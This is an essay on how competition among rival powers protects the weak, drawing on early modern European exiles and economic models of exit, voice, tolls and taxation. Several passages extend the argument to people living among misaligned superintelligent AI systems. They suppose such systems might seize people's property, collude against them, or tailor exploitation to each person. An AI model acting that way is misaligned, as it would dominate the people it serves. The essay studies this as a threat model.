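# Exit Between Rival Powers as Protection for the Weak: From European States to Competing AI Systems

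## What protection by exit means

Protection by exit is the idea that a weak party gets better treatment when several strong parties compete for it and it can leave one for another. Historians have used it to explain why dissidents and innovators survived in early modern Europe, which was divided among many rival states. It also bears on whether people living among several AI systems much more capable than themselves could gain some safety by moving between them.

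The philosopher Christian Wolff is a good first case, partly because he fits the idea less neatly than he seems to. He taught at Halle, in Prussia, and made its university hugely popular, according to *Big Names*, a profile in the university's magazine, Campus Halensis. His opponents accused him of fatalism and atheism and won over the king, Frederick William I. In 1723 the king gave him 48 hours to leave Prussian territory or hang, according to a University of Rochester course page. Wolff crossed into Saxony the same day and went on to Marburg, in Hesse. The university there had offered him a post before the crisis, and the ruling Landgrave received him with honour, according to the encyclopedia article *Christian Freiherr von Wolff*. More than two hundred books and pamphlets for or against his philosophy appeared before 1737. Another encyclopedia entry, *Wolff, Christian (1679–1754)*, mentions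 invitations from Utrecht and from the academies of Russia and Prussia. Frederick William himself eventually tried to bring him back. After the king died in 1740, his son Frederick II tried to recruit Wolff for the Prussian Academy. Wolff refused at first, then accepted a chair at Halle and arrived there on 6 December.

### The chain

Behind stories like this one lies a claim with five links:

1. Several independent powers exist.
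2. The weak can reach them.
3. At least one of them will take the weak in.
4. The power they leave loses something when they go.
5. That power therefore restrains itself.

Historians often call the first condition fragmentation. A more exact term is competitive fragmentation, which means the division of power among several independent rivals within reach of the same people. Exit means leaving one of these powers for another, or credibly threatening to. Whether a threat is credible depends a good deal on the outside option, which is the best a party can get from someone other than its present partner, and on the switching cost, which is everything a person loses by moving. Wolff had an excellent outside option, because Marburg had made him an offer before he needed it, and a low switching cost, because he kept his profession. A Prussian peasant in a dispute with the same king had neither advantage.

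Wolff's case is strong evidence that a scholar could leave and that his departure was a loss. Other states were within reach, one of them wanted him, and Halle lost a famous teacher. The case is much weaker evidence that the prospect of such a loss restrained rulers, since Frederick William himself insisted that Wolff leave and threatened to hang him. Wolff was later recalled mostly because a new king had different tastes. The old king's overtures to Wolff are better evidence because they show the same ruler changing his mind, but he did so only after Wolff had left.

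Exit can protect people through refuge or restraint. Refuge protects people who leave, and it requires only a reachable power willing to admit them. Restraint protects people who stay, because the ruler behaves better for fear of losing them, and it requires the whole chain. Most of the famous stories are about refuge. The economic historian Joel Mokyr holds that fragmentation mattered because rulers could not coordinate their suppression of new ideas, but in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005) he doubts that competition consistently led governments to hold on to their most creative citizens.

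### Hume, Gibbon and Kant

Three eighteenth-century authors made separate arguments that writers on the subject usually cite together, as though they were one. Only Gibbon's is mainly about people leaving.

David Hume first argued, in "Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences" (1742), that nothing favoured learning more than a group of neighbouring, independent states that traded with each other. His first reason was about power. People in a large state hardly notice an act of oppression in a distant part of it, but in a small state everybody hears of it at once and discontent spreads. His second reason was about intellectual authority. Among rival states, as Mokyr quotes him, "their mutual jealousy keeps them from receiving too lightly the law from each other". French readers eagerly accepted Descartes's philosophy, but critics in other countries found its weak points, and Newton's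 severest critics were also foreigners. Hume supposed that in China the reputation of Confucius had spread across the empire without resistance.

This protection doesn't require anyone to flee, because books and critics can cross borders while the author stays at home. Hume's point about small states concerns how well complaints spread, and would hold for a small state with no neighbours. In a footnote, he also gave a counterexample to the idea that rivalry protects subjects. China had no serious rivals, he wrote, so it neglected its army. Its militia could not have put down a general revolt, so the emperor had to keep his provincial governors under general laws. On this account, the absence of rivals protected the subjects. Whether or not Hume was right about China, the mechanism is a serious objection, because states that compete with each other build armies, and a ruler can turn an army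 on his own people.

Edward Gibbon, whose starting points Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2026) places close to Hume's, thought a persecuted man could escape a tyrant in modern Europe but not in the Roman Empire. In the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), in a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman*, he wrote of the victim of an emperor's anger: "To resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly." Land and sea stretched away on every side, and wherever the victim went somebody would seize him and send him back. In modern Europe, he could easily find, in Gibbon's words as Mokyr quotes them, "a secure refuge, a new fortune adequate to his merit", and the freedom to complain.

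Gibbon confidently makes the argument up to the point where another state admits the person who leaves. But a fortune adequate to one's merit would attract mainly people whose merits a foreign court will pay for. Gibbon also thought that modern rulers restrained themselves, but he attributed this to "the mutual influence of fear and shame", which sounds more like the opinion of fellow rulers than the loss of subjects. Mokyr finds Gibbon's picture of the European system somewhat exaggerated, and cites the French and German wars of religion against his description of its wars as temperate and indecisive.

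Kant was interested in the loss to the state. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), he argued that states were now so closely connected that none could neglect its internal culture without losing power and influence among the others. If a government stops a citizen from pursuing his own welfare in a way that leaves others free, the whole enterprise loses energy. Trade suffers first, and with it the state's strength abroad. Rulers therefore lift restrictions step by step and eventually concede general religious freedom. Kant acknowledged that this assumes rulers "know their own interest", which is a large assumption.

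Kant's citizen, too, can stay where he is. He can produce less, which is dangerous for a ruler who has rivals. Unlike Gibbon's version, this one protects people who cannot travel but whose work the state needs. But Kant also described at some length how the same rivalry that makes a ruler value productive subjects makes him spend what they produce on arms. The rulers of his day, he wrote, had no money left for public education because they had committed all of it to future wars. He hoped that the resulting exhaustion would drive states into a league under common laws, so he regarded unregulated rivalry as a stage to pass through.

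All three men had in mind states that shared a good deal. Hume's model was ancient Greece, whose cities spoke one language, and Gibbon mentioned Europe's common religion, language and manners. A common culture lowers the switching cost. If kingdoms had nothing in common, people would be effectively trapped in their own, however many others there were.

### Wealth that can leave

Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), based his account of what restrains rulers on the fact that money is easier to move than people. He started with medieval Jewish merchants, who had gained no protection from moving. Princes robbed and tortured them for their wealth. In Montesquieu's telling, King John of England had one man's teeth pulled, one a day for seven days, until he paid ten thousand marks to keep the eighth. Country after country expelled the Jews. There were many separate powers, and the victims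 did move between them, but each prince could expel the owner and keep the property.

Montesquieu thought the letter of exchange changed this. It was a written order to pay a sum in another place, and he believed Jewish merchants had invented it. It made a merchant's wealth invisible and let him send it wherever he liked. Princes who would have been happy to see a merchant leave still wanted to keep his money. From then on, he argued, sweeping uses of power were bad policy, and rulers had to govern more prudently than they had intended. The Montesquieu scholar Céline Spector points out that the argument relies only on princes' self-interest, not on their reason or virtue.

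Adam Smith made a similar point about taxation in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776): an owner of capital, unlike an owner of land, can take his property to another country if tax officials become too inquisitive. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) writes that both Smith and Montesquieu welcomed movable property as a check on arbitrary rule. He also found the same hope applied to people in a 1778 letter by the French statesman Turgot, who wrote that America's openness to the oppressed of all nations would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". This was a prediction, however, and Hirschman remarks that Turgot was treating a state that loses citizens as if it were a firm that loses customers.

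### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman distinguished two ways that members or customers respond when a firm or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and try to change its conduct by complaint, protest or vote, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, and so gives voice some time to work.

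Exit can strengthen voice. A complaint carries more weight from someone who could leave, and Gibbon's exile gained the freedom to complain only by leaving. But exit can also weaken voice, because a person who has left is no longer there to protest or vote.

Hirschman's 1978 article applied exit and voice to the state, with mixed results. Emigration in the nineteenth century did not harm the countries of origin and may have helped Europe towards democracy. In the twentieth century, Ireland and East Germany came to see emigration as a threat to the state's existence, and both reacted strongly, though in very different ways. Small modern states can keep people by providing public goods, which is the kind of response Turgot hoped for. But a state that fears losing people can also stop them from leaving. In a note, Hirschman mentions H. J. Nieboer, who connected open resources with slavery around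 1900, about when the historian Frederick Jackson Turner was crediting the open frontier with American democracy. If workers can leave for free land, an employer may offer them better terms or enslave them, and the ease of leaving does not determine which he does.

The article's warning about reform is more serious. Movable wealth restrained princes who wanted to plunder in Montesquieu's day, but in Hirschman's, capital flight made needed reforms harder to introduce. In both cases, owners could punish a government for policies they disliked by moving their wealth elsewhere, and they may strongly dislike a tax to pay for schools. Exit gives people influence in proportion to what they can take with them, so those with the least to take may end up worse off because their neighbours are free to leave.

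### A balance of power is something else

Protection by exit depends on strong parties fearing the loss of the weak. Rivals that merely fear each other can maintain a balance of power for centuries without the weak gaining anything.

Montesquieu's chapters on colonial trade, which directly follow his praise of the letter of exchange, show that powers can compete without letting the people under them take their business elsewhere. Spain and Portugal asked Pope Alexander VI to settle their rival overseas claims, and he drew a line between them. Other nations refused to respect it. The Dutch drove the Portuguese out of most of their settlements in the East Indies, and several countries planted colonies in America. Yet under what Montesquieu calls "a fundamental law of Europe", only the mother country could trade with its own colony, and a trade agreement between two mother countries did not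 open the colonies of either. A planter who disliked his own country's prices could not lawfully deal with rich buyers in the other countries. Montesquieu thought the mother country's military protection made up for this, but nobody offered any such compensation to the Africans whom the same powers shipped to American mines.

Such an arrangement is called collusion, an open or tacit agreement among rivals not to compete for the weaker party. The rivals can fight over territory and still respect each other's hold on the people inside it, which leaves the first link of the chain intact but breaks the third.

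### From states to AI systems

In the AI version, the strong parties would be superintelligent AIs, which are far more capable than humans at nearly every task, and humans would be the weak party. Some or all of the AIs might be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers or users intended. A person can move allegiance between powers in the form of custom, labour, data, property, votes or legal authority. A customer can pay a different provider, and a worker can help run a different system. Voters and officials can decide which system gets control of a power grid or a court's records.

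The familiar case of exit is a customer leaving a company, as people already do when they drop one AI product for another. Departures hurt the company because it needs revenue, and it also depends on employees who can quit. Courts can make it honour a cancellation, and it cannot lawfully seize the property of a customer who leaves. Much of what makes exit from a company safe and effective comes from this legal and economic order, which customers did not create and rarely think about.

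An AI that acts on its own account might have none of these weaknesses. How much it would lose if people left depends on AI independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human cooperation. At an independence of 0.95, the AI would lose a twentieth of its output if every human withdrew, and a negligible amount if one person did. Independence also determines the AI's disagreement point, which is what it is left with if bargaining fails. A highly independent AI is left with nearly everything, while the humans might be left with very little, particularly if no court could stop the AI from taking what they had meant to carry to its rival. Under a single dominant AI, meaning one system or merged group of systems that no rival can check, humans would be in the position of Gibbon's Romans.

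Many possible arrangements fall between a software company and that empire, and the historical argument applies to some better than others. How well it applies depends on what humans would still have that rival AIs want and cannot simply take, and on whether those AIs would bid against each other for it or agree to divide it.

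## When competition among the strong helps the weak: economic models

The simplest economic model of protection by exit needs only subtraction. Suppose each subject of a ruler produces 100 a year. A neighbouring ruler takes 20 from each of his own subjects, and moving there costs the equivalent of 30 a year. Someone who moves keeps 100 − 20 − 30 = 50, so the home ruler can take up to 50 before anyone gains by leaving. In general:

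limit on taking = rival's take + switching cost

In this formula, a ruler's take is what he collects minus the value of what he provides. If he taxes 60 and supplies courts and roads worth 25, he takes 35. The formula also assumes that people would be equally productive in both places. If a lawyer would earn only 70 across the border because he doesn't know the law there, the limit on his ruler's take rises to 80.

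The letter of exchange that Montesquieu described lowered the cost of switching rulers, and a ruler who confiscates property at the border raises it. How much the rival ruler takes matters just as much. If the rival takes 70 and moving costs 30, the home ruler can take all 100. Even if moving were free, he could take 70.

How low the rival goes depends partly on whether he can offer newcomers special terms. If he can, he gains from a newcomer who pays him even 1, so bidding for new subjects pushes their rate towards 0. The most the home ruler can take then falls to 30, the cost of moving. If the rival has to treat everyone alike, a low rate for newcomers reduces what he collects from his existing subjects. Suppose two equally populous states both take 50. To attract the neighbour's people, a ruler would have to go below 20. Even with twice as many subjects, he would then collect less than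 40 for every 50 he collects now. Neither ruler gains by undercutting the other, so both can take well over the cost of moving without any agreement between them.

### Towns that compete for residents

The best-known model of people choosing between governments is about schools and roads rather than tyranny. A government that asks people how much they value a new school can't trust the answers, because everyone hopes somebody else will pay. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout proposed that people reveal what they want by moving. Towns offer different combinations of services and taxes, and a family that wants good schools moves to a town that provides them and taxes residents to pay for them. He assumed people could move freely, knew what every town offered, had many towns to choose from and did not depend on a local job for their income.

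Other economists extended this to misconduct. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) describes a version in which local governments that waste money or take too much for themselves lose out, just as inefficient firms do. If no existing town suits a group of people, a new one may form to attract them.

In Tiebout's model, people move freely, so the switching cost is zero, and new towns keep pushing down the lowest take on offer until a town can take almost nothing. But founding a suburb is much easier than founding a kingdom, and Tiebout's towns sit inside a country whose courts protect a family's property when it moves. Towns also want residents because they help pay for services, so a town has no reason to compete for a family that would cost more than it pays. Even in this very favourable setting, exit protects people roughly in proportion to what they contribute.

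### Empires and systems of states

*Divided We Stand, United We Fall* (Karayalcin, 2008) applied similar reasoning to whole civilisations and called it the Hume-North-Jones mechanism, after Hume and the economic historians Douglass North and Eric Jones. Rulers who compete for a mobile tax base have to respect property more than an emperor whose subjects have nowhere to go. The working paper of the same title (Karayalcin, 2005) gives the model in detail and calls it the Hume-Weber-Jones mechanism, naming the sociologist Max Weber instead of North.

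Each household in the model owns capital, which includes its skills. Its output depends on that capital and on public services such as courts and irrigation, and without services it produces nothing. The ruler sets a tax rate and decides how much of the revenue to consume and how much to spend on services. Very low taxes fund too few services and very high taxes discourage investment, so the economy grows fastest at a rate in between. Subjects are best off when taxes are set at that rate and the ruler consumes nothing.

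An emperor rules people whose cost of moving is infinite. He still restrains himself, because if he takes too much now, the economy grows more slowly and he has less to take later. But he sets a higher tax than his subjects would prefer and consumes the difference. In the system of states, moving costs nothing and households take their capital with them. Any ruler who departs from the subjects' preferred rate loses everyone to a ruler who offers it. All the rulers therefore adopt that rate and consume nothing. (Karayalcin gives rulers a separate benefit from having a minimum population, since otherwise a ruler with no consumption would not care whether his subjects left.)

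The effect of competition depends heavily on the model's parameter values. In Karayalcin's main example, the emperor takes 38% of output and consumes 12% of that revenue. According to the same formulas, competing rulers would take a third of output and spend the same share of output on services as he does. Competition therefore removes only the emperor's own consumption, which is about 5% of output. In an economy a tenth as productive, however, the emperor takes 85% of output and consumes 61% of the revenue, while competing rulers still take a third of output. If the emperor in the main example discounts the future twice as heavily, he takes 43% of output and consumes nearly twice as large a share of the revenue. These figures are illustrations based on convenient parameter values, not estimates for any real empire.

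The model compares only free movement and no movement, but nearly everyone in early modern Europe could move at some cost. That cost creates a problem of trust, which the model avoids. Someone who moves because a new ruler promises to take only 20 will find it costly to move again, so the ruler can raise his take once the newcomer has settled. Rulers who wanted settlers sometimes offered firmer guarantees. Karayalcin mentions a 1106 contract between Dutch peasants and the Archbishop of Bremen, and Catherine the Great's invitation to settlers, which promised self-government and farms free of dues for thirty years.

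Karayalcin's best historical argument is that rulers took more after their states had consolidated into empires. Song China and the early Ottoman and Mughal states had rivals nearby and did well economically, and the Ottomans generally taxed less than the neighbours they conquered. This evidence is more useful than a comparison between Europe and Asia because it compares each empire with its own earlier period. But a conqueror may also tax lightly at first to avoid revolts.

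The comparison of tax levels is less convincing. In figures that Karayalcin cites, the Dutch government collected a quarter of national product in 1688, and the English government about 3% at the end of the century. Akbar's Mughal government in India had collected somewhere between a fifth and a quarter. So the Dutch state taxed about as heavily as the Mughal empire and roughly eight times as heavily as England, another European state. Perhaps the Dutch got more services for their taxes, which would fit the model because it is about taxes net of services. But then figures for gross taxes can't do much to confirm it.

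### Tolls in series and tolls side by side

In Karayalcin's model, two rulers are as good for their subjects as twenty. Two are worse than one in other arrangements, where a person has to satisfy both rather than choose between them.

Suppose merchants travel along a road, and the number of journeys they make is 12 minus the total toll. Collecting the toll costs nothing. A single toll-taker who charges P earns P × (12 − P), which is highest when P is 6. Merchants then make 6 journeys and he earns 36.

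If two independent toll-takers control the same road, every merchant has to pay both. When one charges 4, the other earns most by charging half of the remaining 8, which is also 4. The total toll is 8, so merchants make only 4 journeys, and the two toll-takers together earn 32, less than the single one did. Each ignores that his toll drives away merchants who would also have paid the other. With more toll-takers in series, the total toll rises further and their combined earnings fall further.

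If there are two roads instead, each with its own toll-taker, a merchant needs to pay only one. Whichever toll-taker is cheaper gets all the traffic, so each undercuts the other until the toll is close to 0.

| Arrangement | Total toll | Journeys | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toll-taker | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Two in series | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Five in series | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Two side by side, competing on price | 0 | 12 | 0 |
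| Two side by side, colluding | 6 | 6 | 36 |

Even when officials are side by side, the toll doesn't always fall to 0. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) also considers officials who compete by deciding how many permits to issue. The toll then falls gradually as the number of officials grows. For the same merchants, the toll would be 4 with two such officials and 3 with three.

In *Corruption* (1993), the economists Shleifer and Vishny used the distinction to explain why bribery can be so high in countries with weak governments. When a government cannot control its agencies, each can sell its own permission, and a business that needs all the permissions must pay every agency separately. A strong but equally corrupt government would keep the total lower, because it would be charging for all the permissions together.

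Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested the theory on long-distance trucks in the Indonesian province of Aceh. Their surveyors accompanied drivers on 304 trips and saw them make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants. The number of checkpoints changed during the study for reasons that had little to do with the price of bribes, so the researchers could see how the remaining officials responded. When checkpoints disappeared, a centrally set total would have stayed the same, while payments fixed by custom would have stayed the same at each remaining checkpoint. Olken and Barron found evidence that officials each added their own charge without regard for the others, and that they took advantage of drivers already committed to the route. The study observed actual payments, though truck drivers passing checkpoints are in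 a different position from a population under rival kings.

The economist Mancur Olson described the same problem by comparing roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who has driven the others off and expects to stay, takes less so that people keep producing. He may even pay for roads or defence, because he gets a share of the extra output. Olson and Martin McGuire later developed the argument mathematically. As Karayalcin summarises their result, even a ruler with a monopoly over people who cannot move would limit how much he takes and provide some public goods.

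Roving bandits are numerous, independent and fierce rivals, but their victims can't pay one of them to keep the others away. They are like toll-takers along a single road with so many tolls that traffic has almost stopped. A peasant would have reason to prefer a single stationary bandit, and might do better still with two stationary bandits in neighbouring valleys connected by a passable road. Similarly, a person who can choose between two AI systems for the same task is in a much stronger position than someone who needs the consent of both because one system controls the electricity and the other controls the bank accounts.

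### Whether the mobile protect the immobile

Most people in any state will never leave it, but the economist Buchanan (1995) argued in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* that the few who would leave if treated badly can protect the rest. When states in a federation compete for people and investment, a state can't exploit those who would stay without also losing those who would go. Similarly, shoppers who compare prices keep prices down for everyone else. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which used a survey of over 500 households, argues that a class of informed movers may put similar pressure on local governments, to the benefit of other residents.

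The argument is right but incomplete, because the number of movers needed depends on how far the ruler could raise his take. Suppose a ruler has 100 subjects and must take the same amount from each. Some of them will leave if he takes more than 50, and the rest can't leave at all. At 50 he keeps everyone and collects 5,000. If 17 people are mobile and he raises his take to 60, he loses them and collects 83 × 60 = 4,980. The increase isn't worth it, so the 17 protect the other 83. But if he can take 100, he collects 8,300 from those who remain and comes out ahead despite losing the movers. At least 50 people would have to be mobile for him to gain nothing from that increase. A few movers therefore protect everybody against moderate increases, but they protect against large ones only if something else already limits what the ruler can get from people who stay. Olson's reason for restraint could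 provide that limit, if people would stop producing well before the take reached 100. Movers can also make up for small numbers with wealth, since the ruler cares about how much revenue he loses when they leave.

All of this assumes that the ruler treats everyone alike. If he can tell movers from stayers, he can take 50 from each of the 17 movers and 60 from each of the 83 stayers, and collect 5,830 without losing anyone. The stayers then gain nothing from their neighbours' mobility. Adam Smith's mobile owners of capital come close to a real case. In the passage Karayalcin quotes, Smith observed that governments which tried to tax them had to settle for loose estimates of what they owned. A light tax on capital does not help a farmer if the government can make up the difference by taxing land.

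A ruler can treat people differently without knowing exactly who is who. Olken and Barron found that Indonesian officials charged different amounts to groups they could tell apart. The officials also offered menus of payment schemes, a standard way of getting customers to sort themselves. They did this even though the payments were illegal and nobody could openly publish a price list. A ruler with good records could do it much more precisely, as could an AI system that deals with each person individually and can estimate how likely that person is to leave. Requiring the same terms for everyone would then help most people more than adding another competitor would.

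In Buchanan's federation, the states compete because a central government, strong but confined to a few tasks, stops them from closing their borders to each other. Europe's independent rulers had no such authority above them, and each decided for himself whether people could leave his territory. But Buchanan also worried about the central government's power, and wanted a constitution to keep it from expanding. In his view the United States had failed at this, partly because the Civil War had ended secession as a check on the central government. So someone has to guarantee exit from the states, and people may then need protection from that guarantor.

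### When exit strengthens voice and when it drains it

Hirschman thought the option to leave could strengthen or weaken protest, and Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) works out when each happens. Citizens and the leadership of a state divide a total of 1. If the leadership adopts policy x, citizens get x and the leadership gets 1 − x. If the citizens leave, they get q_C and the leadership gets q_L. These add up to less than 1, so both sides could gain from an agreement under which the citizens stay. Citizens exercise voice by organising before the leadership chooses a policy, which lowers their payoff by w.

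If citizens don't organise, the leadership offers them exactly q_C and they accept. This is the limit on taking in another form. With a rival who takes 20 out of 100 and a switching cost of 30, q_C is 0.5, and the leadership keeps the other half. If citizens do organise, the two sides bargain and split the gains from agreement equally, which gives citizens

x = (1 + q_C − q_L) / 2

Suppose the leadership would have 0.1 if everyone left. Organised citizens then get 0.7 instead of 0.5, so organising is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.2.

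Now suppose moving becomes easier and q_C rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Organised citizens get 0.8 instead of 0.7, so exit has strengthened voice for people who already have it. But unorganised citizens now get 0.7, so organising would add only 0.1 instead of 0.2. If organising costs 0.15, citizens who would have organised before no longer will. In Gehlbach's terms, exit and voice are complements once people have organised, and substitutes when they are deciding whether to organise.

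These citizens are better off, because they now get the full 0.7 instead of 0.7 minus the 0.15 they put into organising. But their position is more precarious, because it depends entirely on the open border. Gehlbach's model runs only once, but if the game continued, a patient leadership might make organising harder while nobody is doing it, so that it takes, say, 0.4. It could then close the border, which would lower q_C to 0.2. Organising would raise what citizens get from 0.2 to 0.55, but that gain of 0.35 is less than the 0.4 it takes, so they would not organise and would end up with 0.2. People who rely on exit therefore have a strong reason to keep up their unions, courts and newspapers even when these seem unnecessary.

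Leaders in the model always gain by making it harder for people to organise. Closing off exit doesn't always help them, because it lets them offer people less but gives those people more reason to organise. This may be why some dictators crack down on dissent while letting dissidents emigrate. East Germany, for example, encouraged some of its most vocal opponents to leave for the West. In the basic model nobody leaves, because citizens are identical and leaders always offer just enough to keep them. But real citizens differ, and Gehlbach suggests that leaders may be happy to lose those most likely to protest.

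In the model, the threat of exit can determine everything the leadership does even if nobody leaves. A low emigration rate could therefore mean either that people are trapped or that the ruler treats them well enough to keep them.

The leadership's own payoff from exit, q_L, makes no difference to unorganised citizens, who get q_C in any case. But the less the leadership would lose if citizens left, the less citizens can gain by organising, and the less likely they are to try. Gehlbach's example is Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up quietly with months of unpaid wages. The worst arrears were at firms that dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear from workers quitting. An AI's independence plays the same part in the argument as q_L. At an independence of 0.95, the gains from agreement would be at most a twentieth of the total, and even perfectly organised humans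 could bargain only for a share of that.

Loyalty can help or hurt citizens. If it makes leaving more painful, the leadership can offer loyal citizens less. This can push them to organise, but in the model the effort of organising cancels out what they gain from it. If loyalty instead makes people more willing to do the work of organising, they may gain. Gehlbach thinks one could tell which effect loyalty has by looking at how leaders treat their most loyal members.

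The model does not easily explain the events of 1989, when East Germans both left and protested in large numbers. Easier exit should have weakened the motive to organise. Gehlbach offers several possible explanations. Protest had become less dangerous, since the Soviet Union had not intervened in Poland or Hungary. The new East German leaders minded the departures more than the old ones had. Departures may also have shown those who stayed that the state was weaker than they had thought, or that their neighbours were just as unhappy. In a 2003 study that Gehlbach cites, Pfaff and Kim found that protest rose with emigration where few people had left, and fell with it where many had. That seems a sensible correction to the model. The first departures may embolden people who stay, but eventually too few remain for a large protest.

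Rival states can strengthen voice even where nobody could realistically leave. Buchanan calls this "virtual exit". People see that a neighbouring government does things differently and start asking why theirs doesn't. He thought that seeing Western life, much of it on television, did much to bring about the revolutions in Central and Eastern Europe, and that the communist governments would have been much safer if all of Europe had been communist.

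### Rivalry that uses up what it protects

Rulers in these models compete by offering better terms, but historically they competed mostly by fighting, and the benefits of that kind of competition may never reach their subjects. Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas model this in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2012). People need protection from bandits, and can either govern and guard themselves or submit to lords who provide protection for profit. Self-government is best for the population but has difficulty surviving. The usual outcome is several competing lords, and their competition uses up all the savings from shared protection. People can end up as badly off as they would have been with no state, or worse.

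In a standard model of contests, waste grows with the number of rivals. Suppose the subjects of a region yield 60 in revenue, and lords divide it in proportion to what each spends on soldiers. A single lord needs no soldiers for this purpose. Two lords spend 15 each, or 30 in total. With three the total is 40, and with six it is 50. The subjects pay 60 in every case. More rivals leave less profit for the lords, as they would in an ordinary market, but the money goes to soldiers instead of lowering the subjects' taxes. These figures don't include the damage done by the fighting.

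Military rivalry can discourage rulers from blocking new technology. Karayalcin cites a model by Garner and Chaudhry in which rulers who block it risk losing territory to neighbours who adopt it. This is close to Kant's argument, and it protects inventors without requiring them to move. But Karayalcin also cites the economist Ronald Findlay's argument that the same rivalry improved European weapons, which Europeans then used to extract resources from the rest of the world. The people whose resources were taken had no choice among the European powers.

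Lords compete for subjects by offering good terms when subjects can choose their lord, and by force when lords can seize them, so rivalry alone doesn't determine which method they use. A lord who wants more peasants will make them an attractive offer if this is cheaper than conquering their village. When his own peasants start looking for another lord, he can improve their terms, or he can forbid them to leave, as many landlords in eastern Europe did when labour was scarce.

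## Scholars and dissidents who crossed borders in early modern Europe

Mokyr argues that Europe's dissident scholars survived mainly because a ruler could not suppress a new idea without the help of other rulers, who would not cooperate. He makes little use of the motive in the economic models, where rulers restrain themselves because they would lose revenue if people left. He points out that Britain was one of Europe's most successful economies and also one of the most heavily taxed, and that most of the tax Europeans paid in this period went on wars.

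### Why suppression failed

Mokyr finds that no society in the period was unusually tolerant of new ideas, and people fled in several directions. Thomas Hobbes left England and Hugo Grotius left the Netherlands, both for Paris, while Descartes lived in the Netherlands for many years. Some dissidents also wanted others silenced. Philipp Melanchthon, a leading Protestant reformer, wrote in response to Copernicus's astronomy that wise rulers should "tame the unrestraint of men's minds".

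Authorities could silence an author for good only if all those within his reach agreed on what to forbid and acted against him. Their quarrels usually prevented this. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV, a hardliner, alienated the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and denounced as a heretic the cardinal who led the Catholic reaction in England. According to Mokyr's *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017), the Jesuits would have liked to suppress Copernican astronomy but could not impose their will north of the Alps.

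Having many states to flee to can protect a heretic even where every ruler is intolerant, but only if the rulers are intolerant of different things. Suppose he can reach ten states, and each has a 90% chance of banning his doctrine. If the rulers decide independently, the chance that all ten ban it is only 35%, and with twenty states it falls to 12%. But if all the rulers take their doctrine from the same church, the chance of a complete ban is 90% however many states there are.

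Power was also divided inside states. Universities, boroughs and guilds often had their own jurisdictions, and the central government of the Dutch Republic was weak. Spain was the main exception, because church and crown worked closely together there and kept new ideas out. Mokyr's newest book focuses more on Europe's guilds, monasteries, cities and universities and contrasts them with the extended clans around which China organised itself, according to the Conversations with Tyler episode *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth*.

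In Mokyr's account, rulers eventually learned that persecution was futile and mostly gave it up. Even a king who was happy to lose a heretic would gain little by driving him out, because the heretic would keep publishing from the next country. This restraint doesn't come from fear of losing people, and it protects only those a ruler wants to silence, not a peasant he wants to tax or conscript.

### An audience larger than any ruler's territory

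Fragmentation can't be the whole explanation. Mokyr concedes in a VoxEU column that India and the Middle East also had many rival rulers for long periods, and that Africa was even more divided, yet none of them had an industrial revolution. He thinks their scholars lacked a large enough audience. A treatise on astronomy takes years to write however many people read it, and few scholars would make that effort for the readers of a single duchy.

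The French sociologist Jean Baechler had already argued that political fragmentation needed to occur within a shared culture. As Mokyr puts it, the market for ideas had to be much larger than the unit of control. An author is safest when most of his readers live under other rulers. A single ruler controls his entire audience both in a world empire and on an isolated island, where the audience is also tiny.

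European scholars had an audience in the Republic of Letters, a network whose members exchanged letters and printed books across national and religious borders, with Latin as their common language. They competed for reputation, which the whole network judged, and a good reputation attracted posts and pensions from patrons. It also made exit much easier, because a famous scholar had good prospects elsewhere and kept his reputation, his most valuable asset, when he moved. A duke could dismiss his mathematician, but he couldn't lower the man's standing in Paris or Leiden.

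The Chinese scholar Chu Shun-shui had no such network. He supported the Ming dynasty, which fell in 1644, and fled first to Annam, in what is now Vietnam, where the authorities imprisoned him. Japan twice refused to let him stay before relenting, and he eventually became adviser to a powerful lord and had a considerable following. His work remained unknown in China until later refugees found it in Japan after 1898. Mokyr presents him as one of very few Chinese scholars whose careers resembled those of Europe's exiles. This comparison is tentative because Mokyr's data cover only 24 people from Asia and the Middle East.

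Mokyr has shifted his emphasis from movement towards this shared audience. In 2005 he called the mobility of thinkers the main mechanism. The longest chapter of his later book, *A Culture of Growth*, is "Competition and the Republic of Letters", according to a review at Econlib. In *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought* (2017), a reply to other reviewers, he credited Europe's success to political fragmentation combined with intellectual unity. In *Bottom-up or top-down?* (2017), he described fragmentation as "far from a sufficient condition" for sustained technological progress. He has also become more worried about its dangers. His Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), still lists freedom of movement among four conditions for producing new knowledge, but it calls fragmentation a "knife-edge problem" that could end in disasters like August 1914. By his count, between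 1500 and 2000 Europe had only 60 or 70 years without a major conflict.

### Flight and bargaining

Dissidents used Europe's divisions either to flee, which required only a place that would tolerate them, or to play one patron against another, which required somebody who wanted them. The careers below come from short sketches that Mokyr chose to illustrate his argument.

The Swiss physician Paracelsus (1493–1541) protected himself mostly by fleeing. He kept attacking the medical doctrines of his time, and in 1527 he publicly burned the standard textbooks in Basel and barely escaped arrest. He considered himself the subject of no king and kept moving for the rest of his life, so the authorities who repeatedly threatened him never jailed him. This most basic form of refuge didn't depend on anyone valuing him, but it required him to be ready to leave wherever he was.

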